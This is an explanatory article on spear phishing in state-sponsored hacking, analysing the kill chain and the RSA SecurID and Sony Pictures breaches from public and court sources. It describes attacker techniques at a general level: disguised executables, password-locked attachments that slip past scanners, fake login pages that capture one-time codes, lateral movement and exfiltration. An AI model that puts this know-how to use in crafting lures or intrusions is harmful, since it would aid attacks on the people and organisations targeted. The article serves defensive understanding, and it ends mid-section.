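# Spear phishing as the entry point of major state-sponsored intrusions

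## What spear phishing is and what has to follow it

Spear phishing is sending a deceptive message, usually an email, tailored to one person or a small group. The sender wants the recipient to open a file, follow a link or give up a password. Criminals and state intelligence services both use it. Investigators have traced several of the best-known intrusions of the past fifteen years to such messages, including the theft of data from the security company RSA in 2011, the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the blackout in Ukraine in 2015 and the leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016. The messages gave the intruders access, and the damage came from what they did after they got in.

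Ordinary phishing emails go to many people at once. The FBI agent Nathan Shields gives an example in the affidavit attached to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer whom the department accuses of hacking for North Korea. A hacker poses as a bank and writes to a large number of people, hoping that some of them have accounts there. Shields defines a spear-phishing email as a phishing email that is also "tailored and personalized for the intended recipient or recipients", often with facts gathered about them beforehand. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit's public catalogue of intruders' techniques, defines spear phishing more broadly and includes messages aimed at a whole company or industry.

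Tailoring a message can take little writing. Shields alleges that Park's group copied genuine emails almost whole and changed only the links, turning a real Facebook security alert into a false one. The group also opened email accounts in the names of recruiters at one US defence contractor and wrote to employees of other contractors about jobs. The message and its pretext are together called the lure. Any malicious code sent with it is made separately, often by a different person.

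### Three forms

In the first form, the victim only has to open a file, which exploits a flaw in the program that displays it. The second form needs no flaw, because the sender persuades the victim to run a malicious program. MITRE notes that senders often change the program's icon and file name to make it look like a document, and that the email may explain how to get past the computer's warnings. Shields believes the intruders entered Sony this way, with a program whose name suggested a video.

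The third form, credential phishing, installs nothing. The link leads to a copy of a login page, the victim types a password into it, and the intruder uses the password on the real page. A second login step does not always help. CISA's *Phishing Guidance* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and the FBI, describes fake pages that also collect the six-digit code from the victim's phone, which the intruder then enters on the real site. The agencies therefore recommend phishing-resistant authentication, such as hardware security keys. A key works only at the web address where its owner registered it, so it will not work on a fake page even if the user is deceived. Some links are used to steal access tokens instead of passwords. These tokens keep a user logged in or let an application into the account, and MITRE lists "consent phishing" emails that steal them.

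The three forms require different skills. Exploiting a flaw takes someone who can find or buy one and build a file around it. Persuading a person to click past a warning depends more on the story the message tells. A fake login page has to look right and work for a few minutes.

### The kill chain

In the 2000s, the US arms maker Lockheed Martin was receiving emails of the first kind, and three of its analysts drew on that experience to develop what became a standard way of analyzing intrusions. Their paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The paper's version for computer intrusions has seven steps. The right-hand column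 below follows one of the paper's examples, an email that five people at Lockheed Martin received on 3 March 2009.

| Step | What the intruders do | The email of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Research and choose targets | Chose five recipients and copied a real form from the website of an aerospace institute, the AIAA |
| Weaponization | Pack malicious code into an innocent-looking file | Hid an installer and the genuine form inside a PDF |
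| Delivery | Get the file to the target | Sent it in the name of a real AIAA employee |
| Exploitation | Get the code to run, through a flaw or through the user | Used a flaw in Adobe's PDF software |
| Installation | Put lasting malicious software on the machine | Prepared a backdoor that would sit in the Internet Explorer folder |
| Command and control | Open a channel from the machine to a server they run | Set the backdoor to report by ordinary web requests |
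| Actions on objectives | Steal, alter or destroy data, or move on to other machines | Never got this far |

Lockheed Martin's analysts caught the email, so the entries for exploitation, installation, and command and control describe what the analysts found the file was designed to do.

The lure belongs to the delivery step. Attackers use reconnaissance to prepare it, and if the victim runs the program herself, the deception covers exploitation as well. Hutchins and colleagues allow for this when they write that intruders may simply exploit the users. Credential phishing fits the model less neatly because the attacker has no weapon to build and nothing to install. Hutchins and colleagues drew on attacks from 2004 to 2010, when payloads usually arrived through attachments, websites and USB sticks. But even a stolen password only gets an intruder into an account, and the intruder still has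 to do something there.

The same intruders wrote again the next day, and once more on 23 March. The 23 March email had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup", a blank body and a PowerPoint attachment. It was no more convincing than spam, but the attachment exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed Martin knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a fix in May. A flaw that intruders exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix is called a zero-day, though some writers, including Hutchins and colleagues, use the term only for flaws the maker does not yet know about. Zero-days are no longer rare. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review of break-ins from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, found that the first exploitation came, on average, about seven days before the fix was released.

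The new exploit did not help the intruders, because the defenders recognised the installer and backdoor from the earlier attempts and the internet address, which the intruders had also used to reach their webmail on 4 March. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, because one working defence breaks the chain and every repetition gives the defender something to look for. The case gives this conclusion only limited support, because they picked it from their employer's files, the employer had a standing response team, and all five recipients of the first email had received similar ones before. An organisation facing its first such email has no earlier attempts to compare it with.

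### One click, followed through

Lockheed Martin stopped all three attempts, so its example ends before most of the intruders' work begins. An invented example can show the later steps. Ana is a purchasing clerk at a firm that makes industrial pumps. An email arrives from a trade association she deals with, about a form for next month's fair. She opens the attachment, fills in the form and goes back to her invoices, her part in the intrusion finished after perhaps a minute.

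While displaying the form, the file has used a flaw in Ana's document reader to run an installer. The installer has left an implant, malicious software that lets the intruders watch and control the machine remotely. They now have initial access, the first foothold in an account or network, but only on a purchasing clerk's computer. The pump designs they came for are on an engineering server that Ana does not have permission to access, and the intruders do not yet know that the server exists.

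Hutchins and colleagues stress that intruders of this kind control their software by hand rather than leaving it to run by itself. The implant connects to a server the intruders control, and through that channel they learn what else is on the network, who administers it and which passwords they can pick up. They spread from Ana's machine to others (lateral movement). A careful group also leaves a second way in, in case someone cleans the first computer. When they find the designs, they gather the files, encrypt them and copy them out of the firm's network. The copying out is called exfiltration. If they had come to do damage, they would have needed to learn which machines the firm could not do without. The follow-through is all the technical work after initial access, from staying in the network to stealing or destroying what is on it.

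Dwell time is the time between initial access and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins the firm investigated in 2025 and 122 days for espionage cases. The average was 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy implant. Intruders who stay that long often prefer real employees' logins to special software because a login looks like ordinary work.

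If Ana instead types her password into a fake login page, the intruders can read her mail within minutes and may never need an implant. If her mailbox were all they wanted, they would be nearly done. How much more they have to do depends a good deal on how far their final target is from the first person they deceive.

### How outsiders come to know

A victim like Ana's firm would rather not discuss the attack publicly. Much of what people know about real cases comes from four kinds of source, which have different reasons to leave things out.

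The victim usually makes the first statement. RSA, for example, announced its theft itself. The victim has the machines and the staff who used them, but it also has customers, shareholders and regulators to consider. Mandiant notes that a firm that cannot prove how far the intruders got may have to assume the worst and disclose that, which would badly damage its reputation. Firms therefore have a motive to describe a breach as narrow. They also look better if their attackers were brilliant than if their filters were poor, so a victim's use of the word "sophisticated" is weak evidence of how hard the attack was.

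Forensic reports, written by the specialists who examine the machines, are the best source on technique, but they depend on the traces that remain. Hutchins and colleagues write that most detected intrusions yield a few facts about a single step, from which analysts have to work out the earlier steps. Many companies keep activity logs for only 90 days, so an investigator who arrives after 393 days may never learn how the intruders got in. Capable groups also clear the logs.

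Incident response firms see only the clients who hire them, which makes their totals hard to compare. Email phishing was the entry point in 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, down from 14% the year before, while exploited software flaws accounted for 32%. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) ranks phishing first, at over a third of the cases in which the firm could identify the entry point. The two firms' figures cover different periods and clients, and Mandiant counts phone-based deception separately, at 11%. Neither figure reliably shows how often state-sponsored intrusions begin with phishing.

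Prosecutors can compel evidence that no company can get. For the case against Park, investigators used about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent some 85 formal requests to other countries. The resulting affidavit contains detail that is hard to find anywhere else, including test copies of lures that the senders had mailed to themselves. But it presents only one side's case, and Shields states that he means to show only probable cause, the standard for an arrest warrant, and has not set out everything he knows. An indictment is also an accusation, although a grand jury approves it. Park had apparently gone back to North Korea by 2014, and as long as he stays there, no defence lawyer will cross-examine the FBI. The attackers also overwrote so much at Sony that, by Shields's own account, investigators could not fully reconstruct what the attackers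 had done there.

Intelligence assessments can draw on intercepted messages and informants. Agencies publish a judgement, often with a stated level of confidence, and withhold most of the evidence to protect its sources. Outsiders can compare the judgement with what companies and courts have released, but they cannot check the reasoning. Governments also choose when to publish, sometimes for diplomatic reasons.

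All four kinds of source may include an attribution, a judgement of who was behind an intrusion. Much of the technical evidence for attribution is repetition of the kind that exposed the intruders at Lockheed Martin. In the US Department of Justice affidavit, Shields ties separate break-ins to one group through shared devices, accounts, internet addresses and stretches of code. Such links can be strong evidence that the same people carried out two attacks. Showing that they worked for a government requires further evidence, such as evidence of an employer or a salary.

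### Which part was hard

The gaps in this evidence affect any comparison between the deception and the work that followed, and a lure's fame doesn't show how much skill it took. A lure is a short text that anyone can read, and copies survive in mailboxes and email companies' records. The later work happened on machines that the intruders may have wiped. In a long espionage case, the implants may still be in place after the first email is gone.

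The kill chain doesn't show which steps are hard either, since every step in it is necessary and a necessary step may still be easy. Criminals, at least, have found that different groups can do different steps. Mandiant describes groups that specialise in gaining footholds and pass them to others, who carry out the extortion. The median time between first access and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it enters. Much of this activity begins with malicious advertisements and fake browser updates aimed at nobody in particular, so it is weak evidence about states that choose their victims individually.

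For each state intrusion, we can ask whether the deception or the work that followed was the hard part. Some of the signs are visible from outside: how many people received lures before one of them clicked, how long the intruders worked inside the network, how much of their software they wrote for that one victim, and whether they had to understand a business or a machine that few outsiders understand.

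## The theft of SecurID data from RSA in 2011

On 17 March 2011 RSA, an American security company owned by EMC, announced that intruders had copied data about SecurID, its main product. Thousands of companies and government bodies used SecurID to check the identity of people logging in to their networks. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data to try to break into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The intruders had deceived an employee at one of Lockheed Martin's suppliers, or possibly at a supplier's supplier, and then tried to reach Lockheed Martin itself.

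### How a SecurID token works

A SecurID token is a small device, often carried on a key ring, that displays a number that changes every 30 or 60 seconds. To log in, an employee types a username, a password or PIN, and the current number. The number is meant to prove that the person logging in has the token, so that a stolen password is not enough.

Each token holds its own secret value, called a seed, and the customer's login server has a copy. The token and the server put the seed and the current time through the same algorithm:

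code = F(seed, time)

The token and the server calculate the same number without having to communicate. The algorithm was already public in 2011, according to an Ars Technica report reprinted in Darknet's *RSA Finally Admits 40 Million SecurID Tokens Have Been Compromised* (2011), so the token's security depended on keeping the seed secret. Anyone with the seed can calculate the right code for any minute without having the token.

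Stealing a token's seed is much worse than collecting a single code through a fake login page, which the intruder has to use within about a minute. With the seed, an intruder can generate valid codes until the customer replaces the token. The employee still has the token and so has no reason to suspect anything.

To get into an account, an intruder who has a seed still needs the employee's username and PIN, and has to know which of millions of tokens that employee carries. RSA evidently expected intruders to try to get this information by deception. In March 2011 it sent customers a notice, *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, that lists precautions including using strong PINs, warning staff about requests for credentials by email or phone, and checking whether help desks give away useful information.

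RSA was an attractive target because so many organisations relied on it. It had more than 70% of the market for two-factor authentication, according to IDC figures in Dark Reading's *RSA breach leaves customers bracing for worst*, and had shipped some 25 million devices. Ars Technica put the number of tokens in use at 40 million. Darknet's blogger objected that RSA should never have been able to know or regenerate its customers' seeds. If RSA had kept no copies, an intruder would have had much less to steal.

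### From the junk folder to the SecurID data

Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011) summarises a blog post of 1 April 2011 in which Uri Rivner, RSA's head of new technologies, described the attack. The intruders first collected public information about RSA's employees, some of it from social media. They then sent two different emails over two days, with the subject line "2011 Recruitment Plan" and an attached Excel spreadsheet of the same name. The emails went to two small groups of employees whom Rivner did not consider particularly valuable targets. The spam filter put the message in the junk folder, but one employee found it "intriguing enough" to take it out and open the attachment, as Rivner put it in iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA*.

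RSA's figures for the recipients are not quite consistent. *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details* (Rashid, 2011) reports that Rivner later said only four employees had received the emails. The one email that has since become public went to one person, with copies to three others, so if Rivner's count is right, the second email can only have gone to the same people. On any count, the intruders wrote to only a few people and needed just one of them to open the file.

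The spreadsheet looked blank apart from a small X, which marked an embedded Flash object. Excel ran the object as soon as the file opened. The object exploited a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player (CVE-2011-0609), installed an implant called Poison Ivy and closed Excel. The employee saw no warning. The flaw was a zero-day that Adobe acknowledged on 14 March and fixed on 21 March, so RSA could not have protected itself by keeping its software up to date.

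Poison Ivy gave the intruders control of that employee's computer and of every network drive he could open. To reach the SecurID data, they harvested passwords and moved from account to account, including accounts in the IT department, until they had privileged access to the system they wanted. According to eWeek's *RSA's SecurID Breach Started with Phishing Email* (2011), RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, described these steps on a private call with industry analysts, and the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan then made them public.

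The intruders moved the data to staging servers inside RSA, where they combined, compressed and encrypted it, according to FCW's *Anatomy of the attack on RSA* (2011). They then sent the password-protected archives to a hacked machine at a hosting company, collected them from there and deleted the copies.

RSA did not notice the intruders until they were copying the files out. Coviello gave much of the credit for the detection to NetWitness, a network-monitoring product. David Castignola, an RSA vice president at the time, told the podcast *Malicious Life* in 2021 (season 3, episode 116) that an employee had seen a data stream that looked wrong and shut down production systems while the transfer was still running. But Litan said that the alerts had not scored high enough to make anyone stop the attack at once, and that RSA had not protected its own systems with the behaviour-profiling methods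 it sold to others.

Nobody has publicly established how long the intruders had been inside RSA's network. The email that became public dates from 3 March, and RSA detected the data transfer at about the time of Adobe's announcement on 14 March, so the intrusion may have lasted less than two weeks. Jon Oltsik, another analyst on Coviello's call, thought several months was likely. Sam Curry, RSA's chief technology officer in 2011, has said he first heard of an incident during the company's annual conference in mid-February, about two weeks before the email. His colleagues believed they had contained it. If that incident involved the same intruders, they did not first get in through the 3 March email.

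### The email F-Secure found

Rivner called the email "crafted well enough" to trick an employee into retrieving it from the junk folder. Outsiders could not check this for five months because antivirus researchers could not find the message or the spreadsheet. Timo Hirvonen, an analyst at the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, kept looking and eventually wrote a tool that searched the company's tens of millions of malware samples for Flash objects. One of the results was an Outlook message with the spreadsheet attached. Someone, probably an employee of RSA or EMC, had uploaded it on 19 March to VirusTotal, a scanning service that passes every upload on to antivirus companies, so they had all had the file since the spring without knowing it.

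The sender forged the address so the email appeared to come from Beyond.com, a recruiting website. The text was one line: "I forward this file to you for review. Please open and view it". It did not address anyone by name or explain why Beyond.com had the file. If the intruders had studied RSA's staff on social media, they used what they learned to choose recipients and a topic, and put very little of it into the message.

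The exploit attacked a previously unknown flaw in Flash, which ran on 96% of the world's Windows PCs, according to Krebs on Security (2011), so it was useful against almost anyone. Each use also risked hastening a fix, because the victim might notice the attack. The fix came a week after Adobe acknowledged the flaw. The exploit also made up for the weak lure, since the employee only had to be curious enough to open a spreadsheet.

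This exploit was also used against other targets. The day before RSA's announcement, the security firm FireEye published an analysis of another spreadsheet that used the same flaw and had a title about risk and security organisations. The intruders who wrote to RSA may therefore have got the exploit from someone else rather than finding the flaw themselves.

F-Secure concluded that the email and the implant were not advanced, but that the exploit and the plan to reach a security vendor's customers by attacking the vendor were. After reading Rivner's post, Wanner (2011) went further in *RSA/EMC* and found very little in the attack that was particularly sophisticated. RSA had called it "extremely sophisticated", and Rivner described the attackers as very organised and experienced. These judgements partly concern different things. The tools were mostly ordinary, as Wanner noted, but working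 through other people's accounts to a closely held set of files takes practice that a malware sample does not show.

Curry gave a different account of how the attack began in Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 117*. He said that the intruders had first hacked one of RSA's recruiting partners, whose security was much weaker, and that the email came from a partner who regularly exchanged recruiting spreadsheets with RSA. An email from a known contact, with the kind of file that contact usually sends, would have been a far more convincing lure than the one F-Secure found.

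The two accounts are hard to reconcile. An attacker can forge a Beyond.com address without breaking into Beyond.com, and the public email reads like a message from a stranger. A note from a regular correspondent would also be less likely to land in the junk folder. But there were two emails, and Curry may have meant the other one. RSA's early statements were also vague enough that Litan, who had heard Coviello's briefing, said only that she believed the recipients were RSA employees. Curry was in a position to know, but he was speaking ten years later and did not produce the email. His version remains possible, but the Beyond.com email is the only lure outsiders have been able to examine.

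### What the intruders took

RSA never published a list of what it lost. In the open letter of 17 March, Coviello wrote that the intruders had extracted "certain information", some of it related to SecurID. He added that RSA was confident this did not allow a successful direct attack on its customers, though it could weaken their logins as part of a broader attack. A follow-up notice included the question of whether the intruders had taken customers' token records, but RSA answered only that the attackers would still need information that customers alone held.

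In *Breach of Trust* (2011), the security writer Jeffrey Carr read this as an admission that the intruders had taken everything RSA had on SecurID. That doesn't follow, because a thief with only half the records would also need the part held by customers. But if RSA had known its seeds were safe, it would have had good reason to say so. In June, unnamed sources close to RSA told Ars Technica that the intruders had compromised seeds.

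Curry and Castignola have since given a more favourable account. Cybereason, the security firm behind the podcast, describes them in *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 1* as newly released from a ten-year non-disclosure agreement. They said the stolen SecurID material was inside an encrypted container, and that the employee who shut down the systems had stopped the transfer about halfway. The container was useless without its key, but in March RSA could not tell whether the intruders also had the key. When senior managers met to decide on a response, one person said the company did not have to say anything. Coviello rejected the idea, and RSA disclosed the theft within a day of concluding it had happened.

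According to Curry, the intruders tried again about five weeks after the first attack but failed because RSA's systems were still shut down. The company assumed at the time that they wanted the other half of the file. In October it reviewed the evidence and decided that they had probably come for the key, which meant that they had not got it in March. Curry therefore calls the breach "probably a non-event". He said RSA chose not to announce this because customers had already replaced what they needed to and more news coverage would only hurt them.

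The inference from the second attempt is weaker than he makes it sound. Intruders who already had the key could also have come back for the rest of the file or for data on newer tokens. Curry mentions evidence from October that pointed to the key, but does not say what that evidence was.

His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the attack on Lockheed Martin in May. Coviello wrote to customers on 6 June that RSA had confirmed four days earlier that the attackers had made some use of the data stolen in March. He called it part of "an attempted broader attack", according to IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Softpedia's *RSA Offers to Replace All SecurID Tokens Following Lockheed Martin Attack* went further, reporting that the intruders were said to have used cloned SecurID tokens. Lockheed Martin said it had blocked them before they stole anything sensitive.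 It suspended remote access for a week and changed every employee's token.

Cloning tokens would have required usable seeds, so if the intruders did clone them, Curry is wrong about the key. If they had only half of an encrypted container that they could not open, it is difficult to see what they could have used against Lockheed Martin. They might have taken other, unencrypted data from RSA, such as customer records, but that is a guess.

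RSA also offered new tokens to a large part of its customer base. AFP's *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports that Coviello told *The Wall Street Journal* the company was ready to replace them for "virtually every customer we have". Ars Technica took the offer as proof that the old tokens no longer provided the security they were supposed to, but RSA made it four months before the review that Curry describes. A company that merely could not rule out the loss of its seeds might well have made the same offer to anxious customers.

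In July, the security practitioner Murray (2011) advised the average SecurID user to do nothing rather than replace their tokens, because the added risk did not justify the cost of a change. An attacker would still have to get each employee's other login details, so the advice was reasonable for a firm that no state was likely to single out, but less reassuring for a defence contractor.

Coviello's June statement deserves more weight than Curry's conflicting one from 2021. Coviello spoke within weeks of the attack and against his company's interest, and Lockheed Martin could have contradicted him. Curry's version clears his former employer and rests on a review that outsiders have not seen. But Coviello did not say that the stolen information was seeds, so his statement is consistent with a smaller loss than the press reported.

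### Two groups and one country

Curry also described two teams of intruders inside RSA's network. RSA's analysts had left the first in place for a while to study it. It consisted of about eight people who were "almost exactly" twelve hours out of step with RSA's office in Massachusetts, took regular lunch breaks and were not very talented. The analysts were about to remove this team when they discovered the second, which was more skilled, worked much longer hours and had hacked the first. Curry said both teams came from the same country, and he was fairly sure from the start that the first was in China.

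RSA had already attributed the attack to two groups working for an unnamed "nation state", as TechYes' *NSA Director blames China for a 'great deal'* recalled in March 2012, although the podcast presents the second team as a secret revealed after ten years. Curry's detail about one group hacking the other is harder to confirm. If it is right, the more capable team may have reached RSA's data by taking over the other's foothold, without deceiving anyone at RSA. The two teams might also have arrived at different times, which would help explain why witnesses disagree about when the intrusion began and which email started it.

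General Keith Alexander, who headed both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, publicly accused China of the attack at a Senate hearing on 27 March 2012. When Senator Carl Levin asked him for unclassified examples of Chinese cyber attacks, Alexander named RSA. He called the ability to do this to such a company "a high-order capability" and said that China had taken some of RSA's "underlying software", according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). He gave no evidence and declined to discuss other cases. His description of what was taken does not match anyone else's, unless he was using "software" loosely to include the seeds.

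The technical clues available to outsiders are consistent with his statement but do not prove it. F-Secure found that the implant contacted a domain that had appeared in similar espionage attacks over a long period, which connects the RSA intruders to earlier operations. The spreadsheet FireEye examined had last been saved by a user called "Linxder", a name its researchers linked to a known Chinese hacker. But that file came from a different attack that used the same flaw, so at most it is evidence of where the exploit was made. Working hours are also weak evidence, because Beijing, which is twelve hours ahead of Massachusetts in summer, shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Perth.

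Even if the hackers were in China, the government's role was debatable. Scott Henderson, a military analyst at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, told Krebs in 2011 that the attack might have been the work of the Red Hacker Alliance, a loose network of Chinese nationalists. He thought that Beijing tacitly approved of such people and used what they collected. Alexander may have had intelligence that excluded this explanation. The two teams Curry described, one keeping office hours and the other better trained, sound more like paid staff than volunteers, but their behaviour on a network does not show whether anyone employed them.

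### Reaching customers through a supplier

F-Secure's explanation of the motive, the usual one at the time, was that a state wanted military secrets from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, could not get past their SecurID logins, and so went after the company that made the tokens. RSA also believed that the attackers wanted defence information, and it replaced defence companies' tokens first, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. The public evidence does not show whether the intruders had already tried the contractors and failed.

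A contractor that receives targeted emails every week trains its staff and keeps a response team, as Lockheed Martin did. Its supplier's junior employees may be easier to deceive, and the contractor has no control over which emails they open. If Curry is right about the recruiting partner, the intruders used this approach twice, going through a recruiting firm to reach RSA and then through RSA to reach Lockheed Martin. One theft from RSA could also help them attack many of its customers. A leaked memo from L-3 Communications, another defence contractor, reportedly described an attack with duplicate tokens, and Northrop Grumman suspended remote access to its network. RSA confirmed only the Lockheed Martin case.

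But the data stolen from RSA gave the intruders, at best, one part of a login. They still had to obtain usernames and PINs from people at Lockheed Martin, match them to the right tokens, and then behave enough like the real employees to go unnoticed. By contrast, the attackers of SolarWinds, a software supplier whose compromise came to light in December 2020, got their own code into customers' networks through the supplier's updates. RSA's announcement also put its customers on guard about two months before the attempt on Lockheed Martin. The intruders could have avoided that only by copying the data without being detected.

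Deceiving an RSA employee was the easiest part of the operation. The email had one line of text, went to a few people, and worked even though the spam filter had caught it. The exploit was harder to obtain, and finding and removing the SecurID data took skill, although RSA's weak internal monitoring made that easier. RSA detected the intruders before they had finished. It confirmed only one attack on a customer, which failed at the last step, on a network whose defenders had been dealing with intruders of this kind for years.

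## The attack on Sony Pictures in 2014

Unlike the RSA intruders, who relied on a flaw in Flash, the people who broke into the film studio Sony Pictures Entertainment in the autumn of 2014 seem to have got in without exploiting a software flaw, by persuading an employee to run a program. About two months later they wiped thousands of the studio's computers and published its emails, financial records and unreleased films. The US government blames North Korea, which denies involvement. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two television journalists to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un.

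Most public knowledge of how the attack began comes from a 2018 US Department of Justice affidavit against Park Jin Hyok. In it, FBI agent Nathan Shields alleges that Park belonged to a group that attacked Sony and later robbed Bangladesh Bank.

### Searches and test lures

North Korea's official news agency called on the United States to ban *The Interview* in the summer of 2014. On 2 September a Facebook user called "Andoson David" began searching for Sony, its employees and people who had worked on the film. The profile had a photo of a baby, a list of favourite sports teams and *The Interview* as its only favourite film. On 4 September someone opened an account as "John Mogabe" and renamed it "WatsonHenny" about an hour later. One of its profile pictures showed a real reporter. The same device logged in to both accounts on seven days that month, often minutes apart, so Shields thinks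 one person ran both or two people worked closely together.

The group also looked for ways to reach its targets. Someone added seventeen addresses to the address book of one Gmail account, all variations on the names of three of the actors and apparently guesses at their email addresses. On 22 September a member of the group registered with a Sony file-sharing service. The same day, someone using a North Korean internet address scanned one of Sony's web servers.

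On 2 September "Andoson David" also sent a malicious link to someone involved in producing the film. Over the next few days the group tested other lures by sending them to its own accounts. The first, on 3 September, was an invitation to a Hollywood film festival with a link to malicious software. At 1:31 a.m. on 6 September Facebook sent "Andoson David" a real warning about a login from a new device. By 7:34 a.m. the group had turned it into the false security alert described earlier, addressed to one of the film's actors. A third test imitated a welcome message from Google Drive. Its link appears to have run through a legitimate mass-mailing company, whose service would have let the senders see who had clicked.

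### Lures that failed

On 10 and 11 September "Andoson David" posted a link on the Facebook pages of two of the actors, with the words "Nude photos of many A-list celebrities". The second Facebook account and a Twitter account posted the same link. The link led to a program that the group had put on a legitimate company's hacked web server. Anyone who ran the program saw a screensaver with about ten photos of a model. Meanwhile, the program installed an implant that tried to contact ten control servers, so the intruders could still send it commands if they lost several of them.

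In one careless attempt, "Andoson David" wrote to tell an actor that the actor's nude photos had leaked, but sent the message to an unofficial page that the actor did not run. Investigators later compared the IP addresses of people who had clicked the posted link with Sony's addresses and found no click from Sony's network before the attack. An employee could have clicked at home, but that would not have put the implant on a Sony computer.

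### The email of 25 September

The email that appears to have worked reached a Sony employee on 25 September, more than three weeks after the group's first lure. It was signed with the name of a real executive at a real business, so anyone who looked up the sender would have found a match. The text mentioned a Flash video and said "Here is the link". The file's name ended in "Advertising Video Clips (Adobe Flash).exe", which suggested a video for Adobe's Flash player, but the "exe" extension marked it as a program. The employee could have noticed that the name on the email account, "Nathan Gonsalez", did not match the signature.

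Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony's systems connected seven times to an internet address in China, six of them through this employee's user account. In December a forensic team examined the employee's hard drive and recovered the email and the name of the file. The link no longer worked, but analysis of the program showed that it was set to contact five addresses, including the Chinese one. Shields infers that the employee clicked the link and ran the program, and that this "appears to be how" the group got in. The dates, the user account and the address are consistent with this inference, although he does not explain the seventh connection.

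On 15 October the group sent an employee another email, from "Christina Karsten", supposedly a graphic design student at the University of Southern California with top grades, who wanted Sony to look at her portfolio. The senders may have wanted a second way into Sony's network, or they may have lost the first, since Shields reports no connections to the Chinese address after 6 October. Nobody logged in to the accounts behind these two emails in the months after 21 November, when Sony received its first threat. Shields takes this as a sign that the senders no longer needed the accounts.

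### Two months inside Sony

The program from the September email could describe the computer it was on, list its files and running programs, copy data from memory and delete itself. That was enough to explore one employee's machine, but the intruders' later software shows that they learned much more. One piece had the names of about 10,000 Sony computers written into it. The intruders also had nine scripts for attacking machines that ran Unix or Linux, operating systems common on servers. They seem to have adapted four from known malicious software and written the other five for Sony's machines. Shields concludes that they must have explored the network undetected for a sustained period.

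Investigators also found three copies of Brambul, a worm that spreads by trying long lists of common usernames and passwords on other computers. The intruders may have used it to move between computers on Sony's network, though Shields does not say how much they depended on it. They took financial records, passwords, employees' personal information and several films, including a version of *Annie* that Sony had not yet released.

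On Friday 21 November, senior Sony employees received an email demanding money for unspecified "great damage" that the studio had done. It was signed "God'sApstls" and did not mention the film. The following Monday, employees who logged in saw a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace, with links to long lists of files from Sony's servers. The software behind it spread from the servers to the workstations, overwrote files so that the computers would not run, and displayed the message with the sound of gunshots and a scream. The first report came from Britain and the next from a call centre in Latin America. Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to contain the damage.

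The attackers released the stolen data in batches over the next few weeks. On 5 December they threatened employees' families unless the employees signed a statement against the company. Three days later a public message demanded that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism", and on 16 December another threatened cinemas and told readers to remember 11 September 2001. Sony cancelled the release of *The Interview*, then put it online and in a few cinemas on 24 December. The attackers never leaked the film, although they had broken into and disabled a Sony server that held a copy.

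The wiping destroyed so much evidence that investigators could not fully reconstruct the intrusion. It overwrote the master boot record, which a computer needs to start, and the master file table, the index of where each file is stored. Investigators could still tell from connection logs when data had left the network, but Shields does not explain how the intruders got from one employee's computer to hundreds of servers, or whose passwords they used. This was probably the hardest part of the operation, and it is the least documented in public sources.

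### AMC Theatres and Mammoth Screen

After the wiping, the group turned to AMC Theatres, a cinema chain that planned to show the film. The group sent lures to AMC employees from four email accounts between 2 and 14 December, and a fifth account contained an unsent draft. One sender posed as a real AMC employee and wrote to a colleague whose public profiles listed art as an interest. The message offered a screensaver of the sender's drawings, locked with the password "1". Antivirus scanners often cannot scan the contents of a locked file, and the one-character password made it easy for the victim to open.

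The FBI found no sign that any of these attempts worked. The lure sent to AMC's staff was more personal than the one that apparently succeeded at Sony, but it arrived when the attack on Sony was already in the news, so the staff had more reason to be suspicious.

The other target was Mammoth Screen, a British company preparing *Opposite Number*, a television series about a nuclear scientist captured in North Korea. A North Korean spokesman denounced the series on 31 August 2014. Within days "Andoson David" was researching its producers, sometimes seconds before or after a search about Sony. The group collected the email addresses of seventeen staff members and sent LinkedIn invitations to five of them.

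Intruders broke into Mammoth Screen's network, and the company detected and dealt with the intrusion. Shields does not say how they got in, so the LinkedIn invitations may not have been involved. In early 2016 an internet address registered to Mammoth Screen tried to look up a domain that the group controlled. A surviving implant could have caused this, but so could security staff testing a suspicious link, a possible explanation that Shields gave for similar requests from another company's network. The series was never made, for commercial reasons that Shields describes as unrelated to the intrusion.

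### The Apple ID theory

The attackers published so much of Sony's email that outsiders could search it for the original lure. Stuart McClure, head of the security company Cylance, did so, and at a conference in April 2015 he presented a theory that the attackers began with credential phishing. He had found fake requests to verify an Apple ID in many inboxes from mid-September. The recipients included the studio's chief executive, Michael Lynton, according to Tripwire's *Sony hackers used phishing emails to breach company networks* (2015). CIO's *Sony hackers targeted employees with fake Apple ID emails* adds that the senders also targeted system engineers and network administrators.

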